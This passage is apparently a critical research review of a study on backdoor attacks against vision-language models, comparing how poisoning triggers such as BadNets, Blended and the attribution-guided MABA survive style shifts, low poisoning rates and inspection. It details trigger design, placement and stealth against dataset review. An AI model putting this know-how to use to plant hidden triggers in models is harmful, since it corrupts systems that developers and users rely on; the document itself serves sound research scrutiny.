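DualKey's success swings across the Realism mixtures on both test sets. As the restyled share rose from 80% to 98%, success fell from 91.20% to 1.24% on COCO and from 95.20% to 0.80% on Flickr30K. The swings therefore come from differences between the trained models, not from the choice of test photographs. In the Expressionism mixtures, success on COCO rose steadily with the restyled share, from 1.20% at 20% to 99.34% at 98%. The low result at 20% is odd, because success was 76.72% without any restyled images.

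Variation between runs isn't always this large. Walmer and colleagues trained eight models from different random starting points for each trigger design. Attack success was 98.29% ± 0.31 points for their best optimised patch and 70.50% ± 6.36 points for one of the more variable patches, with ranges of two standard deviations. The comparison is loose because their models were much smaller and each set of eight shared one poisoned dataset. Still, it suggests that the OpenFlamingo version of DualKey has a problem of its own, perhaps that the model learns to combine the patch and the word much better in some runs than in others.

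BadNets' attack success declines steadily through both sets of mixtures and Blended's stays nearly flat, which would be unlikely if chance moved each run by tens of points. The InputAware results look less dependable, because success in the Expressionism mixtures dropped to 13.50% when 60% of the images were restyled and then rose to 32.70% when all of them were. WaNet did better with 20% restyled images than with none, by 13 points for Expressionism and 18 for Realism. Restyling might have helped WaNet slightly, but a weak baseline run seems just as plausible.

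### Image corruptions

Changes in image quality are a different kind of shift from changes in style. The ImageNet-C check by Liang and colleagues covered three triggers, with these success rates:

| Trigger | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blended | 98% | 95% | 100% | 97% |
| LowFrequency | 3% | 50% | 14% | 3% |
| InputAware | 22% | 23% | 23% | 24% |

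Unlike LowFrequency, InputAware is about equally weak under all four corruptions. But its success rate on COCO was only 53.20% without a shift, so the corruptions may have reduced it by little more than half. The test leaves out BadNets, so it can't show whether its noise patch is as sensitive to image quality as to style.

Earlier results suggest that some of these weaknesses aren't inherent in the triggers. In the original WaNet experiments, Nguyen and Tran photographed warped images on a screen and found that the attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time. They also report that the InputAware backdoor survived smoothing and a reduction in colour depth. Both experiments used small classifiers and an attacker who controlled all of the training, whereas the OpenFlamingo attacks fine-tuned an extensively pretrained model.

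### Do static triggers transfer best?

Liang and colleagues conclude that triggers transfer better if they have distinctive patterns and don't depend on a model's gradients or on features specific to one image distribution. Blended fits this conclusion well. BadNets is just as static, but after Expressionism training it did worse than every other trigger except WaNet.

Grouping the results by trigger type gives the claim little support. After Expressionism training, average success on COCO was 53% for static triggers, 26% for content-aware ones and 65% for model-adaptive ones. After Realism training, the averages were 56%, 1% and 24%, so static triggers did rank first. But each type contains only two triggers, and almost all of the static average comes from Blended after either training. The 92-point gap between the two static triggers, Blended and BadNets, after Expressionism training is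 larger than any gap between the types.

The mixing experiment is better evidence for the claim. With 90% restyled images, both static triggers beat all the others on COCO in both styles, although LowFrequency was within 3 points of BadNets in the Expressionism mixture. Liang and colleagues infer that a flaw in the patch's pattern didn't cause it to fail at 100%. That is hard to reconcile with their other reading, that the failure of BadNets is a sign that triggers need distinctive, conspicuous patterns. Without a separate measure of distinctiveness, it's also too easy to call a pattern distinctive because it transferred.

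Their results for text triggers raise a similar problem. They classify GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the question, as model-adaptive, but it kept at least 99% of its success on Flickr30K when they changed the style of the questions. Using a model to design a trigger therefore does not necessarily make the trigger transfer poorly.

The trigger types are also less distinct than they seem. Designing DualKey's patch requires a model, but the finished patch is a fixed 16 × 16 pattern like the one in BadNets. LowFrequency may effectively be static too. The conversion between pixels and frequencies is linear, so adding a fixed amount to one frequency adds the same faint wave pattern to every image. If the attack works this way, as its settings suggest, it is a static trigger whose success fell from 90.52% to 1.00% after Realism training, making it a second exception to the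 claim.

Blended's pattern also covers the entire image, while the BadNets patch is a small square whose position varies. Blended changes the image more, too. In June 2024, Liang and colleagues measured image quality with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a lower value means a larger change, and reported 14.46 decibels for Blended, 20.30 for BadNets and 26.36 for LowFrequency. Blended's mean squared error was therefore about four times that of BadNets. The size of the change can't fully explain how well a trigger transfers, because LowFrequency made the smallest change of the three and still did far better than BadNets after Expressionism training. But the two static triggers differ in so many ways that Blended's success is only weak evidence that being static makes a trigger transfer.

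## Why a trigger stops working on new images

Liang and colleagues give two reasons why a backdoor might fail when the images change. The model may have tied the trigger to the style of the training images, so that the patch alone is no longer enough. Alternatively, the trigger may compete with the ordinary content of the image and lose. A simple score, meant only as an illustration, shows how the two explanations differ:

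banana score = T + S − C

The model answers "banana" if the score is above zero. The score rises with T, the evidence from the trigger, and with S, the extra evidence from an image style that always accompanied the trigger in training. It falls with C, the pull of the image's content towards a normal caption. Replacing a restyled picture with a photograph removes S if the model has tied the trigger to the style, and increases C if trigger and content compete. Either change lowers the score, so a low success rate on photographs fits both explanations.

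### Tying the trigger to the style

When the attacker restyles every training image, every triggered example contains both the patch and the style. The rules "answer banana if there is a patch" and "answer banana if there is a patch in a restyled image" therefore fit the data equally well. The model learns from clean restyled images that style alone should not produce the answer, but training doesn't penalise the narrower rule, which requires both patch and style. Liang and colleagues conclude that BadNets fails because the model doesn't separate the patch from the style.

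A trigger patch can fail on new images even if the model hasn't learned a rule that requires both the patch and a particular image style. In CLIP's image encoder, the vector for each region also includes information from other regions, so the same patch may produce different vectors in a photograph and in a restyled picture. Liang and colleagues tuned the connecting layers but not the encoder, so those layers had to learn the backdoor from the encoder's existing mixture of patch and style.

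Their main evidence is the mixing experiment, in which 2% original photographs were enough to make the attack work in the Expressionism mixture. The narrower rule gives the wrong answer on a triggered photograph, so even a few such photographs push the model towards the broader rule.

The photographs probably did not plant a separate backdoor. If the attacker poisons 5% of the examples evenly, triggered photographs make up only 0.1% of this mixture. When Liang and colleagues trained on photographs alone with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the patch succeeded on 0.66% of COCO images, about the rate expected from real bananas. The model must therefore have learned most of the backdoor from the restyled examples, and the photographs extended it to a new kind of image.

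Adding triggered photographs to the training data makes the trigger work on photographs, but this is still weak evidence that style caused the failure. We would expect the same result if the trigger failed because the patch competes with image content, since triggered photographs would also train the model to give the patch more weight than photographic content.

The style explanation does not easily account for Blended, which still worked on about 99% of photographs even though its triggered training images were all restyled too. The noise might hide the difference between the styles, but adding the same noise to two images x₁ and x₂ at 20% opacity only reduces their pixel difference to 0.8(x₁ − x₂). The encoder may respond to the noise more strongly than this suggests, but nobody has measured that.

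### The RISE maps

Liang and colleagues also rely on their RISE heat maps. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, needs no access to the model's weights, only a score for the output of interest on each randomly masked copy of the image. The importance of a pixel is its average score over the masks that leave it visible:

importance(u) = [1 / (N · p)] · Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(u)

Here u is a pixel, N is the number of masks, p is the average share of the image that a mask leaves visible, Mᵢ is the i-th mask, and f is the score. If the score for "banana" is high when the patch is visible and low when it's hidden, the patch stands out on the map.

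The supplementary material of *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* compares maps of influence across the image for three cases: training and testing on photographs, training and testing on restyled images, and training on restyled images but testing on photographs. In the last case, the patch still has some influence, but other parts of the image have more. Liang and colleagues attribute the trigger's failure to this difference.

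This result fits the competition explanation at least as well as the style explanation. If the model had tied the patch completely to the restyled images, the patch should have little influence on a photograph. But it has some influence, just not enough to activate the backdoor.

The evidence from the maps may also be partly circular. Liang and colleagues don't specify which output they scored. If they scored the caption the model wrote, then when the attack failed, that caption would describe the photograph's content, and the content would naturally have the most influence on it. Scoring "banana" would be more informative, because it would show how much the patch still supported the attacker's answer.

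### Competition between trigger and content

According to the competition explanation, a trigger transfers better when the model relies less on the rest of the image. Liang and colleagues argue that Blended suppresses the image's ordinary content and so lets the trigger dominate. This idea also partly motivates MABA, their attribution-guided attack.

The small BadNets patch leaves nearly all of the original content intact and has to override it, whereas Blended weakens that content across the whole picture. Photographs may also be harder to override than restyled images, because CLIP's encoder probably recognises their content more easily. A patch could therefore trigger the backdoor on an Expressionism image but fail on a photograph, even if the model represents the patch the same way in both.

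To test for competition, Liang and colleagues compared how the CLIP similarity between image and text changed for clean and triggered samples. Their two versions describe the calculation slightly differently, but their reading of the results implies this formula:

difference = Σ(drop in similarity, clean samples) − Σ(drop in similarity, triggered samples)

A positive value means that clean image-text pairs lost more similarity than triggered ones. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the trigger. They reported four values, for models trained on shortened or lengthened answers:

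| Attack | Trigger | Answers used in training | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InputAware | Sparse pattern generated for each image | Shortened | 94.15 |
| DualKey | Optimised patch plus a word in the question | Lengthened | 28.82 |
| WaNet | Slight warp of the image | Lengthened | 15.75 |
| StyleBkd | Question rewritten in Shakespearean style | Shortened | −269.22 |

The signs match the outcomes, since the first three attacks did well in these tests and StyleBkd failed. But four cases can't establish a general relationship, especially since Liang and colleagues chose them for their extreme results and StyleBkd has no image trigger. If the totals are sums over the roughly 20,000 samples in the plots, the average differences are also small, about 0.005 for InputAware and less than 0.001 for WaNet on a scale from −1 to 1.

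More seriously, CLIP similarity measures how well a picture matches a text, not what made the backdoored model choose its answer. The scores for DualKey and WaNet also probably cover only part of the text, because CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens and the lengthened answers were at least 100 words longer than the originals.

Liang and colleagues didn't measure Blended or any model trained on restyled images. Their claim that Blended transfers by suppressing content is therefore an inference from other attacks under a different kind of shift.

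### Training on shorter and longer answers

The answer experiments kept the photographs but used a language model to either condense each caption to at most 20 words or lengthen it by at least 100 words. If the style explanation is right, image triggers should lose little effectiveness, because the training and test images still look alike.

The published Flickr30K results for Blended, LowFrequency, WaNet and InputAware are hard to interpret because the June 2024 version and the conference supplement list them under opposite column headings. For InputAware, this reverses the conclusion. The 2024 version reports a success rate of 78.81% with shortened answers and 26.11% with lengthened ones, while the supplement reports the opposite.

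The 2024 headings are probably right. The main text of the conference paper also describes shortened answers as helping InputAware, and the supplement's text attributes StyleBkd's 0.49% success rate to shortened answers, although its table lists that figure under lengthened ones. But the supplement also explains InputAware's 26.11% as an effect of compressed answers, and that result may never have occurred.

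The table below uses the 2024 headings. The Flickr30K baselines for Blended and InputAware come from dividing published success rates by their ASR-G scores.

| Trigger and test set | Original answers | Shortened answers | Lengthened answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blended, Flickr30K | Over 99% | 99.84% | 99.64% |
| LowFrequency, Flickr30K | 94.60% | 95.19% | 92.23% |
| LowFrequency, COCO | 90.52% | 92.50% | 80.88% |
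| WaNet, Flickr30K | 81.30% | 97.23% | 96.25% |
| InputAware, Flickr30K | About 48% | 78.81% | 26.11% |
| InputAware, COCO | 53.20% | 80.84% | 45.10% |
| DualKey, COCO | 76.72% | 2.20% | 95.46% |

Most of the changes are small or positive, but Liang and colleagues overstate the result when they write that changing the answers helped all attacks. Lengthening the answers weakened InputAware and, on COCO, LowFrequency. Shortening them nearly eliminated DualKey's effect, although this could be chance, since DualKey's results also varied greatly in the image-mixing experiments.

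These exceptions would have been a good test of the CLIP measure, but Liang and colleagues reported it only for the condition in which each attack did well. If a positive value predicts success, the value should be negative for InputAware after training on lengthened answers and for DualKey after training on shortened ones.

InputAware's gain could also have a simpler explanation. Training code often averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so shortening the clean captions would give the banana sentences a larger share of the total, much like raising the poisoning rate. Lengthening the captions would do the opposite. This fits the results for both InputAware and LowFrequency without assuming that image regions compete. It doesn't explain why WaNet improved with both kinds of answers, unless WaNet's baseline came from a poor training run.

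### Triggers inside the model

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked at what happens inside a model when a trigger works. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) examined attention in LLaVA-1.5. On clean images, the model spread its attention over relevant regions. On poisoned images, its attention shifted towards the trigger from layer to layer, which the study calls attention collapse.

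The trigger seems to win a competition for visual attention, but probably only when it is small. *TCAP* (2026) analyses an idealised model that puts all its visual attention on the trigger. If the trigger occupies k tokens, the entropy of that attention, a measure of how widely it is spread, is at most ln k. A 16 × 16 pixel patch touches at most nine of LLaVA-1.5's tokens, so the limit is ln 9 ≈ 2.2, compared with ln 576 ≈ 6.4 for attention spread evenly over the whole image. For some other triggers, *TCAP* finds no significant drop in entropy.

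The Blended trigger may work differently from the patch. *BackdoorVLM* applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate the influence of image regions, to two example images. Attention was concentrated on the patch but spread out for Blended, which suggests that the model may need to detect only part of the Blended pattern. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, Blended made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer on 97.3% of triggered inputs, while the patch never did.

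Redundancy is a third possible explanation for Blended's transfer. If the pattern provides evidence in every region of the image, a change of style could spoil much of that evidence and still leave enough. In the illustrative score, Blended would then have a large T instead of a small C. I think this is at least as plausible as the idea that Blended suppresses content, and it fits how easily models learn the trigger even without a shift.

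Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, provide some support for redundancy. They studied image classifiers, not VLMs, and computed the average change in a layer's activations when they added the trigger:

r = (1/n) · Σᵢ [a(x̂ᵢ) − a(xᵢ)]

Here a(x) is the vector of activations for image x, and x̂ᵢ is the triggered version of xᵢ. Adding r to the activations of clean images at every token produced the attacker's class in 93.7% of cases on average. Removing the direction of r from the weights reduced average attack success from 97.7% to 6.7%. Unlike an attention map, these interventions show that the direction has a causal role.

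Adding r across all tokens worked from the earliest layers for static triggers, but was less effective in those layers for WaNet and InputAware because these triggers vary from image to image. Karayalçin and colleagues also note that detecting Blended requires different features in different parts of the image, as the redundancy explanation assumes. But each classifier used a single dataset, so the experiments don't show whether r stays the same when the style changes.

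An experiment by Lyu on TrojVLM, an attack that inserts a fixed sentence into the model's answer, comes closer to testing competition in a VLM. Lyu kept only the 1% of image tokens that contained the trigger and set the rest to zero, and attack success stayed high. When Lyu set every token to zero, the model wrote an ordinary description without the inserted sentence. The trigger's tokens were therefore enough to activate the backdoor, but they may still have carried information about the image's style, because the encoder mixes information between regions before producing them.

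Some internal changes depend on which part of the model the attacker tunes. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on poisoned images and found that the patch substantially changed the concepts captured by its attention heads. After clean training, the patch had little effect on them. Liang and colleagues didn't tune the encoder, so such changes can't explain their results. *EntropyScan* (2026) found abnormal attention to the image in the first layer of a backdoored VLM's language model. The effects of tuning the connecting layers are more likely to appear there than in the encoder.

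### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The attention maps and the match between CLIP scores and attack success are correlations. The mixing experiment did change the training data deliberately, but both of Liang and colleagues' explanations predict its result. Tests for which they make different predictions would be more useful:

| Test | If the model ties the patch to the style | If the patch competes with the content |
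| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant the patch on photographs and try it on restyled images | The patch mostly fails | The patch mostly works, because restyled content is harder to recognise |
| Plant the patch on restyled images and try it on photographs cut into shuffled tiles | The patch mostly fails, because the colours and textures are still photographic | The patch works more often, because few objects are recognisable |
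| Plant the patch on restyled images and try it on photographs with faint, unrelated noise | The noise makes little difference | The noise makes the patch work more often |

The first test is the simplest because it needs only the restyled images that Liang and colleagues already have. Shuffled tiles give less clear evidence because they are also a new kind of image. To test redundancy, one could apply the Blended pattern to only a quarter or half of each photograph. If the attack still succeeds often when most of the picture is untouched, suppressed content can't be the main reason it works.

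The method of Karayalçin and colleagues could test the explanations more directly. The test would compute the trigger direction r on restyled images, then measure how far the patch moves a photograph's activations along r. If the patch moves them much less than it moves the activations of restyled images, that would mean the model no longer represents the trigger in the same way, as the style explanation predicts. If it moves them just as far but the model still writes a normal caption, the photograph's content probably has a stronger effect on the caption than the patch does.

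## Attribution-guided trigger placement and the evidence for it

If a trigger competes with the ordinary content of an image, an attacker might do better by placing it on the content that most influences the model's output. Attribution methods can help find that content by estimating how much each part of an input influenced the output. Liang and colleagues use this approach in the multimodal attribution backdoor attack (MABA), which they present as an improvement on triggers that transfer poorly. MABA computes the trigger's position from the image and its caption, whereas BadNets places its patch at a random spot in each image.

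### Scoring the regions of an image

MABA takes its attribution method from *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The method is designed to explain a classifier's decision using as little of the image as possible. It divides the image into a grid of small squares, ranks them with an existing attribution method, and groups squares of similar rank into regions, so a region can contain squares from different parts of the image. A score F then measures how well a set of regions explains the decision when everything else is black.

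F is supposed to be submodular, which means that a region adds less to a set that already contains more. For any set A inside a larger set B, and any region r outside B:

F(A ∪ {r}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {r}) − F(B)

For example, a sheep's woolly back adds less to the explanation of "sheep" once the set contains the face. Chen and colleagues also require that adding a region never lowers F.

There are more than 10 billion ways to choose ten regions out of 50, but a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that raises F the most, needs only 455 evaluations of F. If F has both properties, a 1978 theorem guarantees that the greedy set scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of that size.

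Chen and colleagues build F from four terms with equal weights:

- Confidence is high if a network trained to estimate its own uncertainty is sure of its prediction from the selected regions.
- Effectiveness is high if the selected regions differ from one another.
- Consistency is high if the selected regions together resemble the target in the model's feature space.
- Collaboration is high if the rest of the image, without the selected regions, no longer resembles the target.

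Their proof that F is submodular makes the strong assumption that every added region contributes to the explanation. The effectiveness score adds up each selected region's distance to its nearest neighbour in the set, so two regions at a distance of 1 from each other score 1 + 1 = 2. Adding a third region with the same features as one of them lowers the total to 1, because the two matching regions now each score 0. The consistency score can also violate submodularity. If the model recognises a face only when both halves are present, the second half adds more once the first is in the set, whereas submodularity requires that it add no more than before.

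The 63% guarantee may therefore not hold for many real images, although a greedy search can still find sensible regions. The guarantee also applies only to F, so it does not show that a high-scoring set of regions is a good place for a trigger.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two face datasets and one bird dataset. On average, it beat the earlier HSIC-Attribution method by 4.9% on a test that deletes the most important regions first and by 2.5% on one that inserts them first. Most of these images have one subject and one correct label. A COCO photograph often has several objects, and its caption may mention only some of them, so it is less clear which regions explain the caption.

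### From two masks to a trigger

Liang and colleagues replace the class label with text. They join a question Q to an answer Y and search for the regions that best match the result:

max F(R*, Concat(Q, Y)), where R* ⊆ R and |R*| ≤ k

R contains all the regions of the image, R* contains the selected ones, and k is the maximum number that can be selected. In Liang and colleagues' overview diagram, CLIP compares the image with the text. The search therefore finds regions that matter to CLIP, which may not be the ones that matter to the VLM under attack. They don't specify which of the four terms they use. They couldn't use the confidence term unchanged, because CLIP wasn't trained to estimate its uncertainty in the way it requires.

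*Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* runs the search twice for each image. The regions that support the correct answer form the clean mask mᶜ, and the regions that support the attacker's answer form the poisoned mask mᵖ. According to its supplementary material, each search uses the other's question and answer as a negative example, so it favours regions that match its own text but not the other's.

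The number of regions in each mask is the smallest k that meets two conditions:

ΔF(k) ≈ 0 and ΔF(k + 1) ≤ ΔF(k)

ΔF(k) is the gain in the score at step k. In practice, the search stops when another region would add almost nothing to the score. If F is submodular, the gains in a greedy search never increase, so the second condition is redundant.

The final mask removes the overlap:

m = mᶜ − (mᶜ ∩ mᵖ)

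The trigger goes on regions that support the correct answer but not the attacker's. Regions that support both are probably excluded because, if the attacker's answer is "banana", the model could learn to respond to a slightly banana-like object instead of the trigger.

The last step blends a pattern τ into the image x wherever the mask is above zero:

x̂ = (1 − α)x + ατ, with α = 0.5

The pattern is a grid of yellow ovals, each 10 pixels wide and 20 high, at 30-pixel intervals across the whole image. The mask determines which ovals appear.

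Suppose a photograph shows a sheep in a pen next to a yellow bucket, and the correct caption is "a sheep stands in a pen". The invented numbers below are the gains in F from adding each region to the clean mask.

| Region | Added first | Added after the head | Added after the head and fence | Added after the head, fence and bucket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheep's head | 0.50 | – | – | – |
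| Sheep's body | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Fence | 0.25 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Yellow bucket | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | – |
| Sky | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The greedy search picks the head, the fence and the bucket, for a total of 0.80, then stops because the body would add only 0.01. Suppose that in the search for "a banana", the yellow bucket scores 0.30 and nothing else adds much. The poisoned mask then contains only the bucket. Subtracting the overlap leaves the head and the fence, so the ovals appear there. Where an oval covers a grey pixel, RGB (120, 120, 120), blending it with the trigger's yellow, (255, 216, 0), gives a dull yellow, (187.5, 168, 60).

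In this example, the sheep's body gets no ovals, although on its own it would be the second-best evidence for "sheep", because a submodular score avoids redundant regions. That is useful for a short explanation but less useful for hiding content, since the model can still recognise the sheep from its body. The collaboration term counteracts this by measuring what the rest of the image still conveys, so it matters whether Liang and colleagues kept that term.

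The ovals don't hide much of the selected regions either. They are half transparent and cover about 17% of the area if the 30-pixel interval is measured from centre to centre, or 8% if it is the gap between ovals. If MABA works by weakening the ordinary content, it weakens it only slightly.

The published procedure also takes the correct answer as an input. Unlike a fixed patch, this method requires a caption for each new photograph, followed by both searches.

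A variant called MABA* adds a text trigger. It uses a small language model to find nouns, verbs and other chosen parts of speech in the question, then puts symbols such as brackets around them. Liang and colleagues chose these symbols because they are rare in training data.

### ASR-G on three models

Liang and colleagues compared MABA with BadNets, and MABA* with DualKey, on OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2 at a poisoning rate of 5%. The table below gives Expressionism before the slash and Realism after it, with the swapped style headings corrected.

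| Trigger | OpenFlamingo | Otter | BLIP-2 | Published mean | Mean of all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 0.13 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.01 | 0.318 | 0.27 |
| MABA | 0.81 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.682 | 0.61 |
| DualKey | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 0.56 | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.638 | 0.54 |
| MABA* | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.834 | 0.72 |
| Blended | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.986 | 0.985 |

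In the paper's main result, MABA raises the mean ASR-G of BadNets from 0.318 to 0.682. The abstract describes this as a 36.4% increase in attack success, but the 0.364 difference is in ASR-G, not in the share of images on which the attack works. The published means also omit the last BLIP-2 column, one of the six scores in every row. With all six scores, the means are 0.27 and 0.61, and the gain shrinks only slightly, to about 0.345, because the missing column lowers both averages.

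The average combines very different results across models. On OpenFlamingo and Otter, the mean score rises from 0.16 for BadNets to 0.80 for MABA, but on BLIP-2 it falls from 0.475 to 0.235. One BadNets score on BLIP-2, 0.94, makes up more than half of that trigger's total and may be a fluke. If so, MABA might be better than BadNets on BLIP-2 too, but its scores of 0.21 and 0.26 would still mean that it transfers poorly on that model.

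OpenFlamingo and Otter are very similar, so the evidence for MABA effectively covers two kinds of model, and MABA works well on only one of them.

Liang and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 is more robust because attackers can change fewer of its parameters. Their earlier results show that this explanation is incomplete. In June 2024, they reported that backdoors formed easily on BLIP-2 when the training images were unaltered, with BadNets succeeding on 99.72% of images and DualKey on 99.92%. BLIP-2 is therefore not hard to poison in general. Blended's scores of 0.98 also show that a backdoor on this model can survive the change of style, so something about the other triggers must fail to carry over.

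The comparison also lacks success rates for MABA. A score of 0.81 could mean that the attack worked on 78% of photographs if the baseline was 96%, or on 65% if the baseline was 80%.

MABA*'s perfect scores on OpenFlamingo and Otter are even harder to interpret because, as with DualKey, part of the trigger is in the question. Special characters alone can be a very effective trigger. In Liang and colleagues' text experiments, GCG succeeded more than 99% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5% with only six characters. MABA* might have worked just as well on these two models without the ovals. The symbols weren't enough on BLIP-2, where the scores were 0.17 and 0.15. Testing the ovals and the symbols separately would show how much each contributes.

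### Position and the other changes

MABA differs from BadNets in much more than the trigger's position. BadNets uses a single opaque square of noise, while MABA uses many half-transparent yellow ovals. On a 224 × 224 image, the full grid would have about 50 ovals, and two of them cover more pixels than the BadNets patch. Repetition alone could help, because the model can miss several ovals in an unfamiliar image and still detect the others. Liang and colleagues attribute the gain to "variable, more concealable trigger patterns", which doesn't single out the choice of position.

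Liang and colleagues did not vary the trigger's position alone in either version of the paper, but the June 2024 version includes an informative comparison. They placed a single yellow oval in the centre of every image, without using attribution. It was a quarter as wide as the image and an eighth as high, so it covered about 2.5% of the image, roughly five times the area of the BadNets patch. The table gives the oval's OpenFlamingo scores on the 2025 scale.

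| Trigger | Position | Expressionism | Realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | Random | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| MABA | Chosen by attribution | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| One large yellow oval | Centre | About 0.98 | About 0.83 |

The centred oval did better than MABA in both styles, so an attacker can get all of MABA's improvement over BadNets on this model without attribution. Colour, size and shape are probably more important than exact position, though the two yellow triggers are too different to show this directly. The Realism gap of 0.06 is small enough to be noise between training runs.

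Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle of the frame, however, so a large central oval will often cover the content that an attribution method would have chosen. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the attacker doesn't need to compute a position for each image, but much weaker evidence that covering important content has no effect.

A constant position might also help in itself. The centred oval always affects the same part of the encoder's grid, whereas the BadNets patch can appear anywhere and cross grid-cell boundaries in different ways. A BadNets patch fixed in the centre would have been a useful control. DualKey's patch is fixed in the centre, but it is a poor substitute for that control because DualKey also uses a trigger word and its results are unstable.

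A fair test of attribution-guided placement would keep the oval pattern the same and compare MABA's masks with random masks of equal area and with masks over the least important regions. If all three transferred equally well, attribution would be unnecessary. If MABA's masks consistently transferred best across repeated training runs, this would support both MABA and the idea that triggers compete with content.

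Attribution may also be less accurate in the setting where MABA is supposed to help. The attacker has to choose regions on restyled training images, while users submit photographs. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* identifies weaknesses in existing subset-selection methods on images outside the training distribution, and proposes using a model's uncertainty to guide the selection. If the masks are less reliable on paintings than on photographs, the trigger will cover different kinds of content during training and use, a problem that doesn't affect an oval fixed in the centre.

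MABA also doesn't fit well with the conclusion that triggers transfer best when they don't depend on the image. Its ovals are a fixed pattern, but their positions depend on the image, the caption and an attribution model. Liang and colleagues seem to require only the pattern to be independent of the image, which is reasonable but leaves their two design principles in tension.

### The resemblance to a banana

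The yellow oval may have another advantage unrelated to its placement. In June 2024, Liang and colleagues said the centred oval was meant to resemble a banana, and "banana" was also the attacker's target word. In 2025 they justified the oval differently, as a simple and distinctive shape that VLMs should detect easily, but it was still yellow.

CLIP's encoder may well represent a yellow oval as slightly banana-like before any poisoning. That association could hold in both photographs and paintings, and poisoning would then only need to strengthen it. A patch of random noise has no such association with the target. Some of the difference between the yellow triggers and BadNets could therefore be specific to this pairing of trigger and target.

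The 2025 supplement includes a test with other target words, which gave these results on OpenFlamingo's usual test sets:

| Target word | Success on COCO | Success on Flickr30K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banana | 96.46% | 95.80% |
| Chair | 96.34% | 95.57% |
| Drugs | 96.83% | 95.94% |
| Bomb | 96.29% | 96.13% |
| Weapon | 96.75% | 95.72% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the target word makes almost no difference. This seems right for planting a backdoor, since a trigger that works as often for "weapon" as for "banana" doesn't need to look like its target.

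The test provides much less evidence about transfer. The supplement doesn't specify the trigger or the training images, but the "banana" result exactly matches the June 2024 result for the centred oval, with a success rate of 96.46% and a clean CIDEr score of 87.52. The earlier result came from training on unaltered photographs. If the tests of the other words used the same setup, the image domain didn't change. Success was also so close to 100% that a modest benefit from the resemblance would have been hard to detect.

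Backdoors barely formed on LLaVA, whose tuning changed only a few parameters, so its captions give a rough idea of what the triggers do by themselves. They mentioned bananas on 1.57% of images with the centred oval, 1.64% with the BadNets patch and 1.34% with WaNet's warp, so LLaVA evidently doesn't just classify the oval as a banana. But a weak resemblance that doesn't change LLaVA's captions could still make the association easier to learn, or help it survive a change of style, in a model where the backdoor does form.

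Repeating the restyling experiment with "chair" as the target would settle most of this. If the yellow trigger kept its ASR-G of about 0.8, the resemblance would be irrelevant. A large drop would mean the published comparison with BadNets overstates how well the trigger would transfer for other targets.

### Blended and visibility

Blended uses no attribution, yet its mean of 0.986 is far above MABA's 0.682 and also above the 0.834 of MABA*, which adds a text trigger. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that Blended is less stealthy because its fixed pattern covers the whole image.

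The image-quality figures from June 2024 partly support them. In the tests at low poisoning rates, the peak signal-to-noise ratio was 14.16 decibels for Blended, 20.59 for BadNets and 23.20 for the centred oval. Blended's mean squared error was therefore about eight times as large as the oval's, and that of the BadNets patch was almost twice as large.

These figures are for the centred oval, and the 2025 version reports none for MABA. MABA may well change the image less than Blended does, because it leaves most pixels unchanged, but its error depends on how many ovals the mask lets through. A mask over a large part of a busy photograph could let through dozens.

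Pixel error is also a crude measure of what people notice. A yellow oval a quarter as wide as the image changes fewer pixels than faint noise over the whole photograph, but someone checking a dataset by eye might well spot the oval sooner, because it is obviously artificial while the noise can look like grain from a poor camera. MABA's rows of small ovals would probably look just as artificial. A study with human reviewers, or with the automatic filters that dataset maintainers use, would test stealth better.

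Varying the trigger's position might make it harder to find by comparing many images, since averaging poisoned images tends to reveal a pattern that stays in the same place. MABA may benefit less from this than its variable masks suggest. If the grid starts at the same corner of every image, each oval can appear in only one place, and the mask only determines whether it appears. Averaging could then still reveal the grid.

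### Poisoning 0.2% of a mixed dataset

Liang and colleagues also tested MABA with a much lower poisoning rate and a larger training set. They assembled 350,000 examples from M3IT, a collection of instruction data, CC3M, a set of captioned web images, and their own data with deliberate shifts in images and text. The following are the published success rates:

| Trigger | COCO, 0.2% poisoned | Flickr30K, 0.2% poisoned | COCO, 0.5% poisoned | COCO, 1% poisoned |
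| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blended | 99.48% | 98.81% | 99.94% | 99.96% |
| BadNets | 81.32% | 64.93% | 97.48% | 99.86% |
| LowFrequency | 76.52% | 96.25% | 93.52% | 96.35% |
| MABA | 95.32% | 94.31% | 97.50% | 98.06% |
| MABA* | 99.98% | 100.00% | 99.88% | 99.96% |

The MABA paper's abstract reports a 97% success rate at a 0.2% poisoning rate. MABA's image trigger alone reaches 95.32% on COCO, slightly below that figure, while the version with added text reaches 99.98%. MABA clearly outperforms BadNets at a 0.2% poisoning rate, but the two are nearly tied on COCO at 0.5%, and BadNets is slightly ahead at 1%.

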